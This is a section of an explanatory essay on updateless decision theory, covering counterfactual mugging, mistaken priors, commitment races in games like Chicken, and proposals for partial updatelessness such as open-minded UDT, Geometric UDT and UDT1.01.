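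Other people can break this second condition by reacting to what the agent knows, or to what she would do with or without the knowledge. In one example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist works out which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. A bystander who saw where the money went offers her a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. A CDT agent who reads the note will take the box it names and can expect only $0.90. She can expect $1 if she chooses without reading it, so she should decline the note.

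In another example, a reliable predictor has forecast whether an agent will look out of the window to check for rain. The predictor put $1 in a black box if the forecast was that she would look, or $2 in a white box if it was that she wouldn't. The weather doesn't affect the money. The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which by her earlier probabilities is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. She should therefore avoid looking.

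A UDT agent can read the note safely. Her policy is to take whichever box she would have taken without it, so she gets her $1. But she too should stay away from the window, because she expects $1 if she looks and $2 if she doesn't. Yudkowsky allows for such cases in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He thinks a rational agent never needs to stay ignorant unless someone specifically punishes her for learning, and he expects the punisher to lose by it.

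### When the prior is wrong

The UDT agent is safe from the note because it does not change the probabilities she uses. But she will also keep using those probabilities if they are badly wrong.

A bad prior can hurt any agent. Someone who starts out certain that a loaded coin is fair will keep believing it however often the coin lands heads, because conditionalisation never raises a probability from zero. If the prior gives the truth some probability, evidence will usually correct an updating agent. It will correct a UDT agent too, as long as what the agent does after one observation doesn't affect what it receives after another. The difficulty for UDT comes from hypotheses under which it does have an effect.

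Demski's essay *in defense of open minded udt* describes a UDT agent that lives on Earth but whose prior gave a 50% chance to its living in Lizard World instead. The lizards there value updating for its own sake, and richly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Let z be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward in dollars. With the usual stakes, a policy of paying counterfactual muggers is worth $450 on Earth, so refusing is the better policy if:

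z × R > (1 − z) × 450

At z = 0.5, any reward above $450 is enough, but at z = 1/1,000, the reward has to exceed $449,550. The agent may have lived on Earth for years without seeing a lizard, and if it updated, it would give Lizard World a probability near zero. But the reward there depends on what the agent would do on Earth, so a UDT agent leaves z at its original value. An agent that first updated on living on Earth and then followed UDT would pay the mugger.

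The lizards could as easily reward an agent for burning its money on Earth. The more detailed the agent's experience, the smaller the reward can be. Suppose the prior gave the agent only a one-in-a-million chance of facing a mugger in its present circumstances. Paying there adds only $0.00045 to the value of its policy. If z is 1/1,000 and the lizards care about those circumstances alone, a reward of 45 cents is enough to outweigh it. But if the prior spread the same 1/1,000 evenly over a million kinds of lizard, each interested in a different situation, the reward would have to be about $450,000 again. The prior may also contain lizards who reward the opposite conduct. Whether they cancel out the first kind depends on the details of the prior, which the agent won't adjust in response to anything it sees.

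Demski thinks this creates a dilemma for the designer. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, but a broad prior is likely to include the troublesome kind of world. One popular broad prior, the Solomonoff prior, gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs.

A defender of UDT can point out that updating agents have a similar problem. Suppose an agent's prior gives a high probability to a god who leaves no trace and rewards people after death for never eating apples. The agent will avoid apples all its life, and updating will not help, because no evidence bears on the god. But an updating agent can dismiss a god who should have left traces and did not, and its designer can correct its expectations with feedback. Neither missing traces nor feedback lowers the weight a UDT agent gives to Lizard World,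 so its designer has to get that weight right at the start.

In the same essay, Demski imagines a Bayesian critic who objects that UDT departs from what looks best on Earth only when the prior makes a benefit elsewhere likely enough to justify it. The critic adds that the prior is the agent's most accurate description of reality. According to work by Ben Levinstein that the critic cites, an agent who rates possible beliefs by how well they would guide her later decisions will tend to rate her own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs, or her own beliefs next year, are more accurate than her current ones without knowing what they are. The critic answers that Alice's prior already contains instructions for using those beliefs once she learns them. But then her prior has to contain every set of beliefs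 she might come to hold, and next year's beliefs may be as large and complicated as the prior.

This problem gets worse the earlier the agent's standpoint is. Staying consistent with an earlier self is appealing when that self knew a lot about the world. But to handle predictors who examined its code before it ran, an agent may have to honour the commitments it would have made before it existed, knowing only what it could work out by pure reason. If it also refuses to update on mathematics, it may follow a bad strategy forever because of one early arithmetic mistake.

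In Demski's essay, a counterfactual mugger returns every week and always bases the offer on the same coin toss or the same digit of pi. Suppose the agent's prior gave a 90% chance that the digit was odd. Each week, the mugger asks for $100 if the digit is even, and awards $1,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 100 = $890 a week. The digit is in fact even. The agent works this out in the first week but still hands over $5,200 a year for the sake of a world in which pi has different digits. Some defenders of UDT accept this result because they see no reason why paying again should be wrong if paying once is right.

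However, updating on mathematics has its own difficulties. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane have proposed that an agent with inconsistent mathematical beliefs can update to make them less inconsistent. Their method requires a consistent account of how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, so it suits someone estimating a constant by random sampling better than someone using one theorem to narrow down what else could be true.

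A commenter on Demski's essay argues more generally that an agent cannot learn fully while remaining perfectly faithful to its prior, because learning eventually means acting on something like updated probabilities. The commenter compares this to the problem of an agent in a world with irreversible mistakes. That agent has to rely on its prior to decide which risks to take, so it never discovers some opportunities it wrongly thought too dangerous to try.

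### Racing to commit

The prior also has to include guesses about other agents, who may be choosing policies in the same way. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can go wrong when each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have done.

His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight without looking, or wait and respond to what the other does. The agent's payoffs are:

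| | Other driver waits | Other driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 0 | −1 |
| Agent commits | +1 | −10 |

If q is the probability that the other driver waits, the two options are worth:

commit: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10

wait: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

Committing is better than waiting if q is above 0.9. If two drivers meet and both put q at 0.95, each values committing at 0.45 and waiting at −0.05, so both commit and each loses 10.

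Both drivers calculated correctly. They crashed because each was 95% confident of meeting someone who would wait, and each met someone who was sure to commit. In a population where everyone reasons like this from the same q, the belief can be accurate only if q is exactly 0.9. If q is higher, everyone commits, and if it is lower, everyone waits. At 0.9, drivers are indifferent, and if one in ten of them commits, they lose 0.1 on average and crash in one meeting out of a hundred.

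Either driver could have prevented the crash by waiting to see what the other did. But anyone who knows that a driver will wait and respond can commit safely, and gains 1 instead of 0 by doing so. A driver with that reputation therefore loses 1 whenever she meets someone who knows of it and wants to take advantage. She would do better to commit blindly when 11q − 10 is greater than −1, that is, when q exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. Good's theorem fails here because, although looking at the other driver is free, her readiness to act on what she sees changes what the other driver does.

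Kokotajlo calls the agents who get into such races consequentialists, meaning that they choose only by the expected consequences of their options, without caring how those options came about. They threaten others whenever they expect the threat to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do.

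Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent can learn about its opponent just by thinking, since even a rough guess at the other's reasoning is a crude simulation of it. So an agent may have a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents of this kind have strong incentives to do it as early as possible.

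Even commitments that are not aggressive can end in disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullying, but they define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gains. Suppose Alice and Bob can have gains of 5 and 8, or of 10 and 0, or any weighted average of these. The Nash solution gives Alice 5 and Bob 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 6.67 and Bob 5.33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. If Alice has committed to fight anyone who demands more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows, and Bob to fight anyone who demands more than the Nash solution allows, they will fight although each sincerely wants only a fair share.

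Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are competent enough to foresee this and choose a better commitment. As a group they would gain by learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others. People seldom make ruinous threats, but he notes that they can't bind themselves at will, while a program might do so by changing its code. He also says that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

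### Learning everything first

It seems an agent should be able to avoid both dangers by learning everything it can before deciding which information to use, since it doesn't have to act on what it knows.

According to Soto, this only moves the problem up a level, because a procedure for choosing which information to use cannot both depend on that information and be independent of it. Suppose a driver sees that her opponent has committed, and must decide whether to take this into account. If her decision depends on what she has seen, so that she swerves because they would otherwise be certain to crash, her opponent could have foreseen and exploited that. If she would decide the same way whatever she saw, she is not using the information and might as well have committed at the start.

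The conflict disappears if the agent knows in advance where each piece of information will matter. Soto gives the example of someone who might face a counterfactual mugging over a distant digit of pi. Her only other use for the digit is to answer a question in a television quiz. She can plan to calculate it for the quiz and then forget it immediately, or she can learn it now and commit to paying that mugger. But real agents seldom know which situations they will face, or even what kinds of things they might learn.

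A UDT agent has to decide from its prior what its acts will depend on, before it can use the information that would show whether it decided well. Soto sees no rule for this that works for every prior. The driver with q at 0.95 and a driver with q at 0.85 will decide differently, and each will be right given her own q.

Soto also suggests that such policies may not survive for long. Committing based on the prior is like staking everything on a favourable bet. It maximises expected payoff by the agent's own estimate, but ruins the agent in worlds where the prior was wrong. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, which limits the fraction of their wealth they stake each time, tend to outlast those who maximise expected wealth. Agents who update might outlast those who don't for a similar reason. But Soto adds that agents who update might also lose most of what they have to opponents who exploit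 them, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger.

### Whether sound agents race at all

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He illustrates the alternative with the Ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then receives slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6 instead of $5, even if they commit to the demand earlier.

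This policy costs Yudkowsky money against someone who really does insist on $6. He would get $4 by accepting every time, but he averages about $3.33 by accepting five times in six. The loss grows gradually with the size of the disagreement, though. If the other player sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they fail to agree about one time in six, which is far better than Kokotajlo's war between two standards of fairness.

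A commenter on Soto's post proposes the same approach for Chicken. A driver who finds that her opponent has committed should sometimes go straight anyway, just often enough to make the opponent regret committing. If she does so with probability s, the opponent's commitment is worth (1 − s) × 1 + s × (−10) = 1 − 11s, which is negative if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. At s = 0.1, an opponent who foresees her policy expects to lose 0.1 by committing, and so would rather wait. If the opponent commits regardless, she expects to lose 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

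Whether this is worthwhile depends on whom she is likely to meet. Let r be the share of drivers who commit regardless of her policy, and suppose the others can foresee her policy and commit only if they would gain by it. If she always swerves, everyone commits against her and she loses 1 each time. If she goes straight a tenth of the time, she loses an average of 1.9 against the share r and nothing against the rest. The second policy is better if 1.9r is less than 1, so r must be below about 53%. Even a fairly pessimistic driver therefore has reason to resist, but she still needs an estimate of r, and she may have to form it before she has met any other drivers.

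Soto replies that the drivers in the share r may have committed for reasons that looked good by their own priors, and may have anticipated resistance and resolved to punish it. He asks why a driver who already knows that her opponent is going straight should want to risk a crash, unless she cares about fairness for its own sake or about opponents she did not meet. A UDT agent can answer that, by its prior, taking the risk deters other opponents, but this answer relies on the prior's estimate of how many will be deterred.

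Another commenter doubts that anyone could predict an agent well enough to exploit it, since it can base its choice on random numbers. Randomizing makes a single choice unpredictable, but it doesn't hide the agent's general tendency. If a driver goes straight at random one time in twenty, committing against her still yields 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 on average.

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he worries that designers might build other kinds of agents. Standard theories of rational choice, including CDT, EDT and ordinary game theory, all describe consequentialists in his sense, and an agent that starts out as one may already be racing to make commitments by the time it could adopt a better theory. Dai is less sure that a solution exists. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't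 know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky has replied that he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and that he was describing properties a solution would need.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued more confidently that agents can resist such pressure by not simulating each other until they have committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now thinks the proposal might at most stop a small overlap between two parties' demands from growing into a disaster.

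Soto thinks this problem gets harder as everyone involved becomes more capable. Cleverer agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Similarly, any sufficiently strong player can beat a human at the board game Go, but no amount of skill makes it easy to beat a copy of oneself. Soto is therefore unconvinced by the common argument that very capable agents will find a solution because they will solve many problems that baffle humans.

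Soto's argument shows that any agent that responds to everything it learns can be exploited by some possible agents. It doesn't show that races to commit will be common, which depends on how many agents start with priors like those of the two drivers who crashed. Soto thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is safe. Yudkowsky's rule removes the reward for excessive demands when the agent making them can foresee the rule and responds to incentives. No one has derived the rule from a decision theory that also covers opponents who committed before they knew whom they would meet.

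## Refusing to update on some things only

Other agents can steer an agent that acts on everything it learns, but an agent that never revises its prior may act on the same mistake forever. A partially updateless agent updates on some kinds of information and refuses to update on others. The main difficulty is deciding which kinds it should update on.

### Eight commitments

In Soto's formal account of the options, an agent updates on a piece of information if some of its decisions would have been different had the information been different. Suppose the agent could learn only three things: how a coin landed, whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and what another driver has committed to do. For each one, the agent can either use the information or freeze it, which means keeping it out of its decisions. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible commitments. One freezes nothing, three freeze one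 item, three freeze two, and one freezes all three.

Some of these commitments are more updateless than others. Freezing the coin and the digit is more updateless than freezing the coin alone, because the longer list contains the shorter one. But freezing only the coin is neither more nor less updateless than freezing only the digit, since each agent uses something that the other ignores. Inclusion ranks 19 of the 28 possible pairs and leaves 9 unranked. With ten pieces of information there are 1,024 commitments, and about 89% of the pairs are unranked. So the commitments don't fall on a single scale from updating on everything to updating on nothing, and being more updateless doesn't make a commitment better or worse.

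Soto's definition of refusing to update is stricter than the one behind UDT. Under it, someone who takes an umbrella only when the sky is grey counts as updating on the sky, even if she chose that policy using her prior. An agent that refused to update on anything in this sense would do the same thing whatever it saw. One can fit UDT into this picture by saying that a UDT agent uses its prior to choose among the eight commitments.

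A real agent could learn infinitely many things, so there are more sets of things it might refuse to update on than there are finite descriptions. The agent can commit only to a rule it can write down. It can list a few things to ignore, or list a few things to update on and ignore the rest. To go beyond finite lists, it needs a general rule, such as ignoring any message that contains the word "dare".

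An agent also cannot list everything it might learn, because there are statements it has never thought of, and just thinking of some of them would show whether they are true. It therefore has to adopt a rule without knowing how the rule will treat every case. It could study the rule further first, but that would also give it information, which it might have preferred not to update on. A simple test is easy to predict but crude. A rule that runs a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each new item can make finer distinctions, but the copy has already seen the item when it decides whether to pass it on. Soto doubts that more formalism would help much here, and thinks researchers will have to examine particular kinds of information.

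### Updating on calculations but not on observations

An obvious place to draw the line is between what the agent works out and what it sees. Someone who has never calculated the trillionth digit of pi is uncertain about it, but unlimited computing power would remove that uncertainty, though it wouldn't tell her how a coin will land. Decision theorists call uncertainty of the kind she has about the digit logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because the theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them.

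The usual test is a version of the counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the digit, and the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even. Before calculating the digit, an agent that thinks odd and even are equally likely assigns paying an expected value of $450, as it would with a fair coin.

Some people doubt that this problem makes sense. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so it is unclear what it would mean to predict what the agent would do after finding that it was even. Nesov answered that the predictor can copy the agent's program, replace the result of the step that calculates the digit with "even", and run the rest. This works when the knowledge is stored in one place in the program. It would be much harder for the statement that 1 is even, because so much of the agent's other reasoning depends on 1 being odd. One critic replied that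 the result would then depend on how the predictor's program makes the change, so there is no objective fact about what the agent would have done.

Another answer, in a discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, uses the length of proofs. When the digit is odd, both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" can be proved, because any conditional with a false first half is true. The predictor could go by whichever has the shorter proof. But if there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, it might supply the shortest proof of both statements, and an agent that was willing to pay could still lose the prize. The predictor can avoid this problem by picking the digit's position at random. The agent then faces an ordinary chance event, like a coin toss, and some positions hold even digits.

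Assuming the problem is well defined, an agent that updates on calculations but not on observations will pay when the predictor uses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit the agent has worked out. It gives up an average of $450 in each mugging of the second kind. It could avoid this loss by binding itself before it calculates the digit, but only if it expected the mugging.

A commenter on Soto's work accepts that drawback, arguing that muggings based on mathematics are rare, that the agent still handles the more common problems involving predictors, and that it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The last claim is too strong. In the mugging above, an agent that knows it will refuse once it has calculated the digit should pay up to $450 to avoid the calculation, so the commenter's defence has to rest on such cases being rare.

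Soto replies that cases with the same structure may be common in bargaining, where an agent learns much about its opponent by thinking. Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken faces a program whose code she can read. If she sees the program steer straight, that is an observation, and the rule requires her to act on her prior. If she deduces from the code that it will steer straight, that is a calculation, so she updates and swerves. She learns the same fact either way and has the same reason to want to resist, so an opponent who wants her to give way only has to make its commitment easy to deduce.

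The line between observation and calculation is hard to draw. Soto appeals to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a sharp boundary between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on the world. The same difficulty arises in practice. An agent may read the digit off someone else's calculator, or it may open a safe whose combination is the answer to a sum, and so learn an ordinary fact by doing arithmetic. A designer can still stipulate a line by treating whatever arrives through the agent's sensors as observation and everything else as calculation. But then an agent with a built-in calculator will pay muggers less often than one that has to read the result from a screen.

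The alternative is to freeze mathematical beliefs too. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* concerns an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. A digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. The agent in control can make 10¹⁰ of its own product, or hand over control and let the other make 10²⁰ of theirs. Before calculating the digit, each would have agreed to hand over control, because an even chance of 10²⁰ is far better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. Afterwards, the agent in control knows that handing over will bring it nothing. To keep the agreement, it has to bargain as though it knew less than it does.

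An agent that always keeps such agreements needs a fixed prior over mathematical statements, and must keep paying even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* thinks this misapplies UDT. They argue that a UDT agent learns from an observation only where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas a calculation can change its view of the whole collection, and so the value of every policy. The commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay. Another pointed out that nobody would have agreed in advance to a deal that depended on whether 1 equals 1, since any agent able to consider the deal would already know the answer. So the deals an agent would have agreed to depend on how much it had worked out at the time.

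### Letting a brief early self choose

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, has built a proposal on that dependence. He limits the computation an agent can use to choose its policy, because an agent that is only told to disregard a digit might calculate it while choosing. An early self with few computing resources picks a program, and a later self with more resources runs it. The early self doesn't know whether the trillionth digit is even, but it can pick a program that calculates the digit and pays the mugger if the digit is even.

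The early self chooses a program based on what it can work out within its budget. The later self can do harder calculations, but it uses the results only as the program directs. In the digit mugging, an early self whose budget is too small to compute the trillionth digit chooses a program that pays. If the predictor used the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4, the early self would know that it was even and choose a program that refuses. A still earlier self that hadn't yet worked out the second digit would have paid to prevent this, so the agent is stable only with respect to facts its early self couldn't work out.

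Garrabrant concludes that when an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its successor and its updateless version are the same. The later self is the agent that the earlier self chose to become, and it follows the policy that the earlier self chose before knowing the hard facts. The designer still has to decide which decision theory the early self uses. If it uses CDT, for example, the later self will ignore forecasts that predate the choice, as any CDT agent's successor does.

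Dai made a similar proposal in 2011 under the name UDT2, but he objects to both. An early self that computes too little may choose terribly because its estimates are so rough, while one that computes too much learns facts it needed to be ignorant of to strike a good bargain. Suppose the predictor replaces the digit with a complicated arithmetical statement, asks for $100 if it is true, and considers awarding the $1,000 if it is false. A hasty early self gives each case a probability of one half, values paying at $450, and chooses a program that pays. A more careful one finds strong but incomplete evidence that the statement is true and puts the probability that it is false at only 1/20. By that estimate paying loses $45, so it refuses. For an ordinary digit of pi, a few more steps of calculation usually make no difference until the agent reaches the answer, and then it loses a deal worth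 $450. The best computation budget therefore varies between problems, but the early self must use one budget for all of them.

Choosing how much time to give a system's early self is harder when there are other builders, because the race to commit is then between builders rather than agents. Each builder can gain by giving its own system's early self less time than would otherwise be best, and Dai expects a harmful competition to compute less.

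In reply, Garrabrant planned to leave the budget as a free setting and use a logical inductor for the early self's beliefs. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. He hoped to prove that the agent does well if the setting is high enough and the problems are far enough beyond its reach. He acknowledged that such a proof would show what a good budget achieves, but not how to choose one. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* mentions another possible remedy, a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent is capable enough to judge. Nobody in that discussion has constructed such a prior.

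### Revising the prior when new possibilities come up

A brief early self may make poor estimates, and it may also fail to consider some possibilities at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, compare this to playing a board game without knowing about a crucial rule. The player has assigned the rule no probability, not even a low one, because she has never considered it. They call the discovery of such a possibility "awareness growth" and ask what a committed agent should do when it happens.

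A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan, which may be impossible if the new rule forbids the move it had planned. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about. It then switches to the policy that is best under that revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done. It still does not condition on its observations.

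Their main example is another version of Chicken. A predictor forecasts Alice's policy perfectly and then dares or swerves, and Alice moves second. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. She knows only of normal predictors, who swerve if they forecast that she will dare no matter what they do. Always daring is therefore worth 0 to her, so she adopts that policy.

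Then she sees the predictor dare. By her original prior, this could not happen to someone with her policy. It makes her think of a crazy predictor, one who dares regardless of the forecast. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice decides what probability, c, she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, and compares two policies for this situation:

dare: c × (−10) + (1 − c) × 0 = −10c

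swerve: −1

She swerves if c is above 1/10. This differs from updating. At c = 0.05, for example, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. If she updated, she would reason that a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy. She would then swerve to avoid a certain crash. The open-minded Alice also concludes that the predictor is crazy, but she dares anyway and crashes, because her policy was a good one by the revised prior.

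At c = 0.2, she swerves, but a normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it dares, she will think it might be crazy and swerve, so it dares. Under the revised prior, swerving loses her 1 against normal predictors 80% of the time, an average loss of 0.8, and saves her 9 against crazy ones 20% of the time, an average gain of 1.8. Being open-minded therefore gains her 1 on average, but only if she accepts losing to normal predictors that dare in order to make her swerve.

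Macé and colleagues also define a cautious variant that revises its policy only when no one could exploit the revision. In the example, the cautious Alice always dares, which is worth −2 under the prior she now accepts. They show that an agent cannot always be both unexploitable and faithful to its revised prior, and they prefer the faithful agent.

One critic objected that an agent with sound beliefs can't expect future updates to shift them in a particular direction, so it gains nothing by planning for those updates. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, the authors deny that their agents violate this principle. They add that the principle doesn't answer their question, since Alice must still decide what to do once the specific idea of a crazy predictor has occurred to her.

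They do not specify what c should be. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses the same. If an agent gave 0.6 and 0.4 to two hypotheses and now gives 0.2 to a newly discovered one, the old ones should fall to 0.48 and 0.32. The rule does not determine the 0.2, and it does not help Alice, who had only one hypothesis about her opponent. It also faces counterexamples, because a new idea can be evidence about the old ones. *Awareness revision and belief extension* reformulates the rule to handle such cases, and recommends that agents keep as much of their earlier reasoning as they can.

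An open-minded agent is not fully stable. According to Macé and colleagues, it might want to close its mind permanently if staying open-minded takes more computation, if it fears that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or if others respond differently to open-minded agents. For example, opponents might find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make that policy a more effective threat.

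Demski applies the idea more widely in *in defense of open minded udt*. He imagines a designer who has a working UDT agent and the right utility function, and wants to install the human prior, which she has narrowed down to two candidates. If the agent splits its prior evenly between them and never updates, the wrong candidate might lead it to do something disastrous by the standard of the right one, so she will want the agent to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse. So the agent should update on evidence about which prior is right, even if it refuses to update on how a coin landed.

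He also considers a blunter condition, Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT, but its prior gradually absorbs old observations, say each one after a year. A mugger who returns every week with the same coin toss then gets $5,200 before the agent stops paying, while one who tosses a new coin each week gets paid indefinitely. This agent is unstable too, because at the outset it values each future payment over the original toss at $450 and so would pay to stop itself from ever absorbing that toss. Demski offers the condition mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

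### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025), from the same line of work, makes a more explicit proposal. In Demski's example, an artificial agent thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will learn which within seconds. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100, and if they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. Demski calls values "nosy" if they also extend to what the agent would have done in the other case. The table gives the prior expected value of each policy with and without nosy values.

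| Policy | Values concern the actual world only | Values extend equally to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Whatever humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite of what they value | 0 | 95 |

A UDT agent learns what humans want and provides it unless the values are nosy, in which case it makes rainbows even after discovering that humans value puppies.

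Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Each must get at least as much as it would from an updating agent. The agent then picks the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that baseline, which is the Nash bargaining solution. With the nosy values, every extra rainbow makes the outcome worse under the puppy hypothesis, so no change from the baseline benefits both. The agent therefore does as well by each hypothesis as an agent that learned what humans value and acted on it.

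Whether the agent pays in counterfactual mugging depends on what counts as a party. If heads and tails are separate parties, the agent sticks to the baseline of refusing, because paying would cost the heads party $100. If a second predictor makes the opposite offer, asking for $100 on tails and rewarding payers on heads, the agent pays both, because each party then gives up $100 and receives $1,000, a gain of $900. But if heads and tails fall under a single hypothesis about how the world works, the agent averages over them, so paying in a single mugging is worth $450. The agent therefore stays updateless about whatever the designer puts inside a hypothesis, and each hypothesis keeps its guarantee against the others.

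A reader objected that if the values are nosy, making rainbows is correct because it has the highest expected value. Demski answers that the designer is uncertain which values are hers, and that Geometric UDT keeps her values, whichever they are, from being ignored completely. But the guarantee also protects unwelcome hypotheses. In Lizard World, lizards reward agents for acting as updating agents would, so the agent gets the full reward there at the baseline and loses it if it starts paying muggers on Earth. If Lizard World is a separate party and gets nothing in return, it can veto every payment, no matter how improbable Lizard World is.

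Demski points out a more general weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, neither can gain without the other losing. The largest possible product of gains is then zero, however much the other hypotheses gain, so the agent is indifferent between the baseline and any improvement for the others. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning, there is no room for bargaining. He suggests requiring agreement only within some coalition that very probably includes the correct values, but has not worked this out.

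### Planned and unplanned observations

In the theory UDT1.01, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor approaches the problem by asking which past self an agent should defer to. An observation is planned if the agent could have listed it at the start and assigned an action to it. Any other observation is unplanned, such as a strange event or a conclusion the agent reaches after long thought about how its actions affect other situations.

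If every observation is planned and the agent knows from the start how its acts affect each outcome, its earliest self can choose the whole policy, as in UDT 1.1. Unplanned observations undermine this. A later self may know things that the earliest one made no provision for, and if the agent has to learn how its acts affect other situations, selves with different experiences may work against each other. Diffractor's solution is to split the effects of an act into groups and judge each by the beliefs of a different self:

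- For the act's ordinary consequences, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For its influence on the past, such as on a forecast, the agent uses the beliefs of the past self that expected the present act to affect it.
- For its influence on branches that did not occur, the agent uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch would.

A further term corrects for cases where an early commitment has a power that a later decision would lack. In each case, the agent wants the decision made by the best-informed version of itself that could still have committed. The version that has just seen the coin is too late to make a commitment covering tails.

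In counterfactual mugging, the agent therefore weighs its $100 by what it believes now, and the prize on tails by what it believed just before the toss. Suppose its original prior treated the coin as fair, but before the toss it had an unplanned insight that heads was 95% likely. Paying would lose $45 on average, so the agent refuses. An agent that stuck to its original prior would pay. If the coin was fair but an unforeseen emergency now makes the $100 worth $5,000 to the agent, paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 5,000 = −$2,000, and it again refuses. A UDT 1.1 agent could make the same exception only if the emergency was on its list. Diffractor describes past promises as soft constraints, which an agent keeps when the stakes are about what it expected and may break when they turn out to be far higher.

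UDT1.01 also requires less calculation. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are about a million complete histories, and tracking how behaviour in each one affects all the others would take about a trillion numbers. UDT1.01 mostly tracks how behaviour in each situation affects overall expected utility, which takes closer to a million. Similarly, someone can know that refusing to reveal secrets serves her well without tracing which of her conversations benefited. Diffractor would like to group similar situations to reduce the number further, but has no principled way to do so.

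The case for leaving a decision to a later self is the usual case for free information, which is that the later self can choose the better act in each situation. Diffractor's argument assumes that committing to an act now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that act. This assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment but is too simple to predict a later choice, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong. Diffractor calls the assumption dubious and remains somewhat unsure which decisions an agent should leave to which self. According to Soto, related unpublished results by Diffractor show that updateless policies can do well in the long run, but only in environments where not too much information is harmful to learn.

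### A predictor nobody thought of

Alice's game can test all four approaches. Suppose a designer builds an agent to play it without considering crazy predictors. The agent expects a policy of daring to make any predictor swerve, and then it meets one that dares. Assume that on reflection the designer would have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.2, and so would have judged swerving the better policy.

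| Approach | What stays frozen | What can change | Move after the predictor dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on calculations only | Observations | Results of the agent's own reasoning | Unclear |
| Brief early self | The choice of program | Whatever the program allows | Probably dares |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Observations of known possibilities | The prior, when a new possibility comes up | Swerves |
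| UDT1.01 | Earlier beliefs about forecasts and other branches | Beliefs about ordinary consequences | May swerve |

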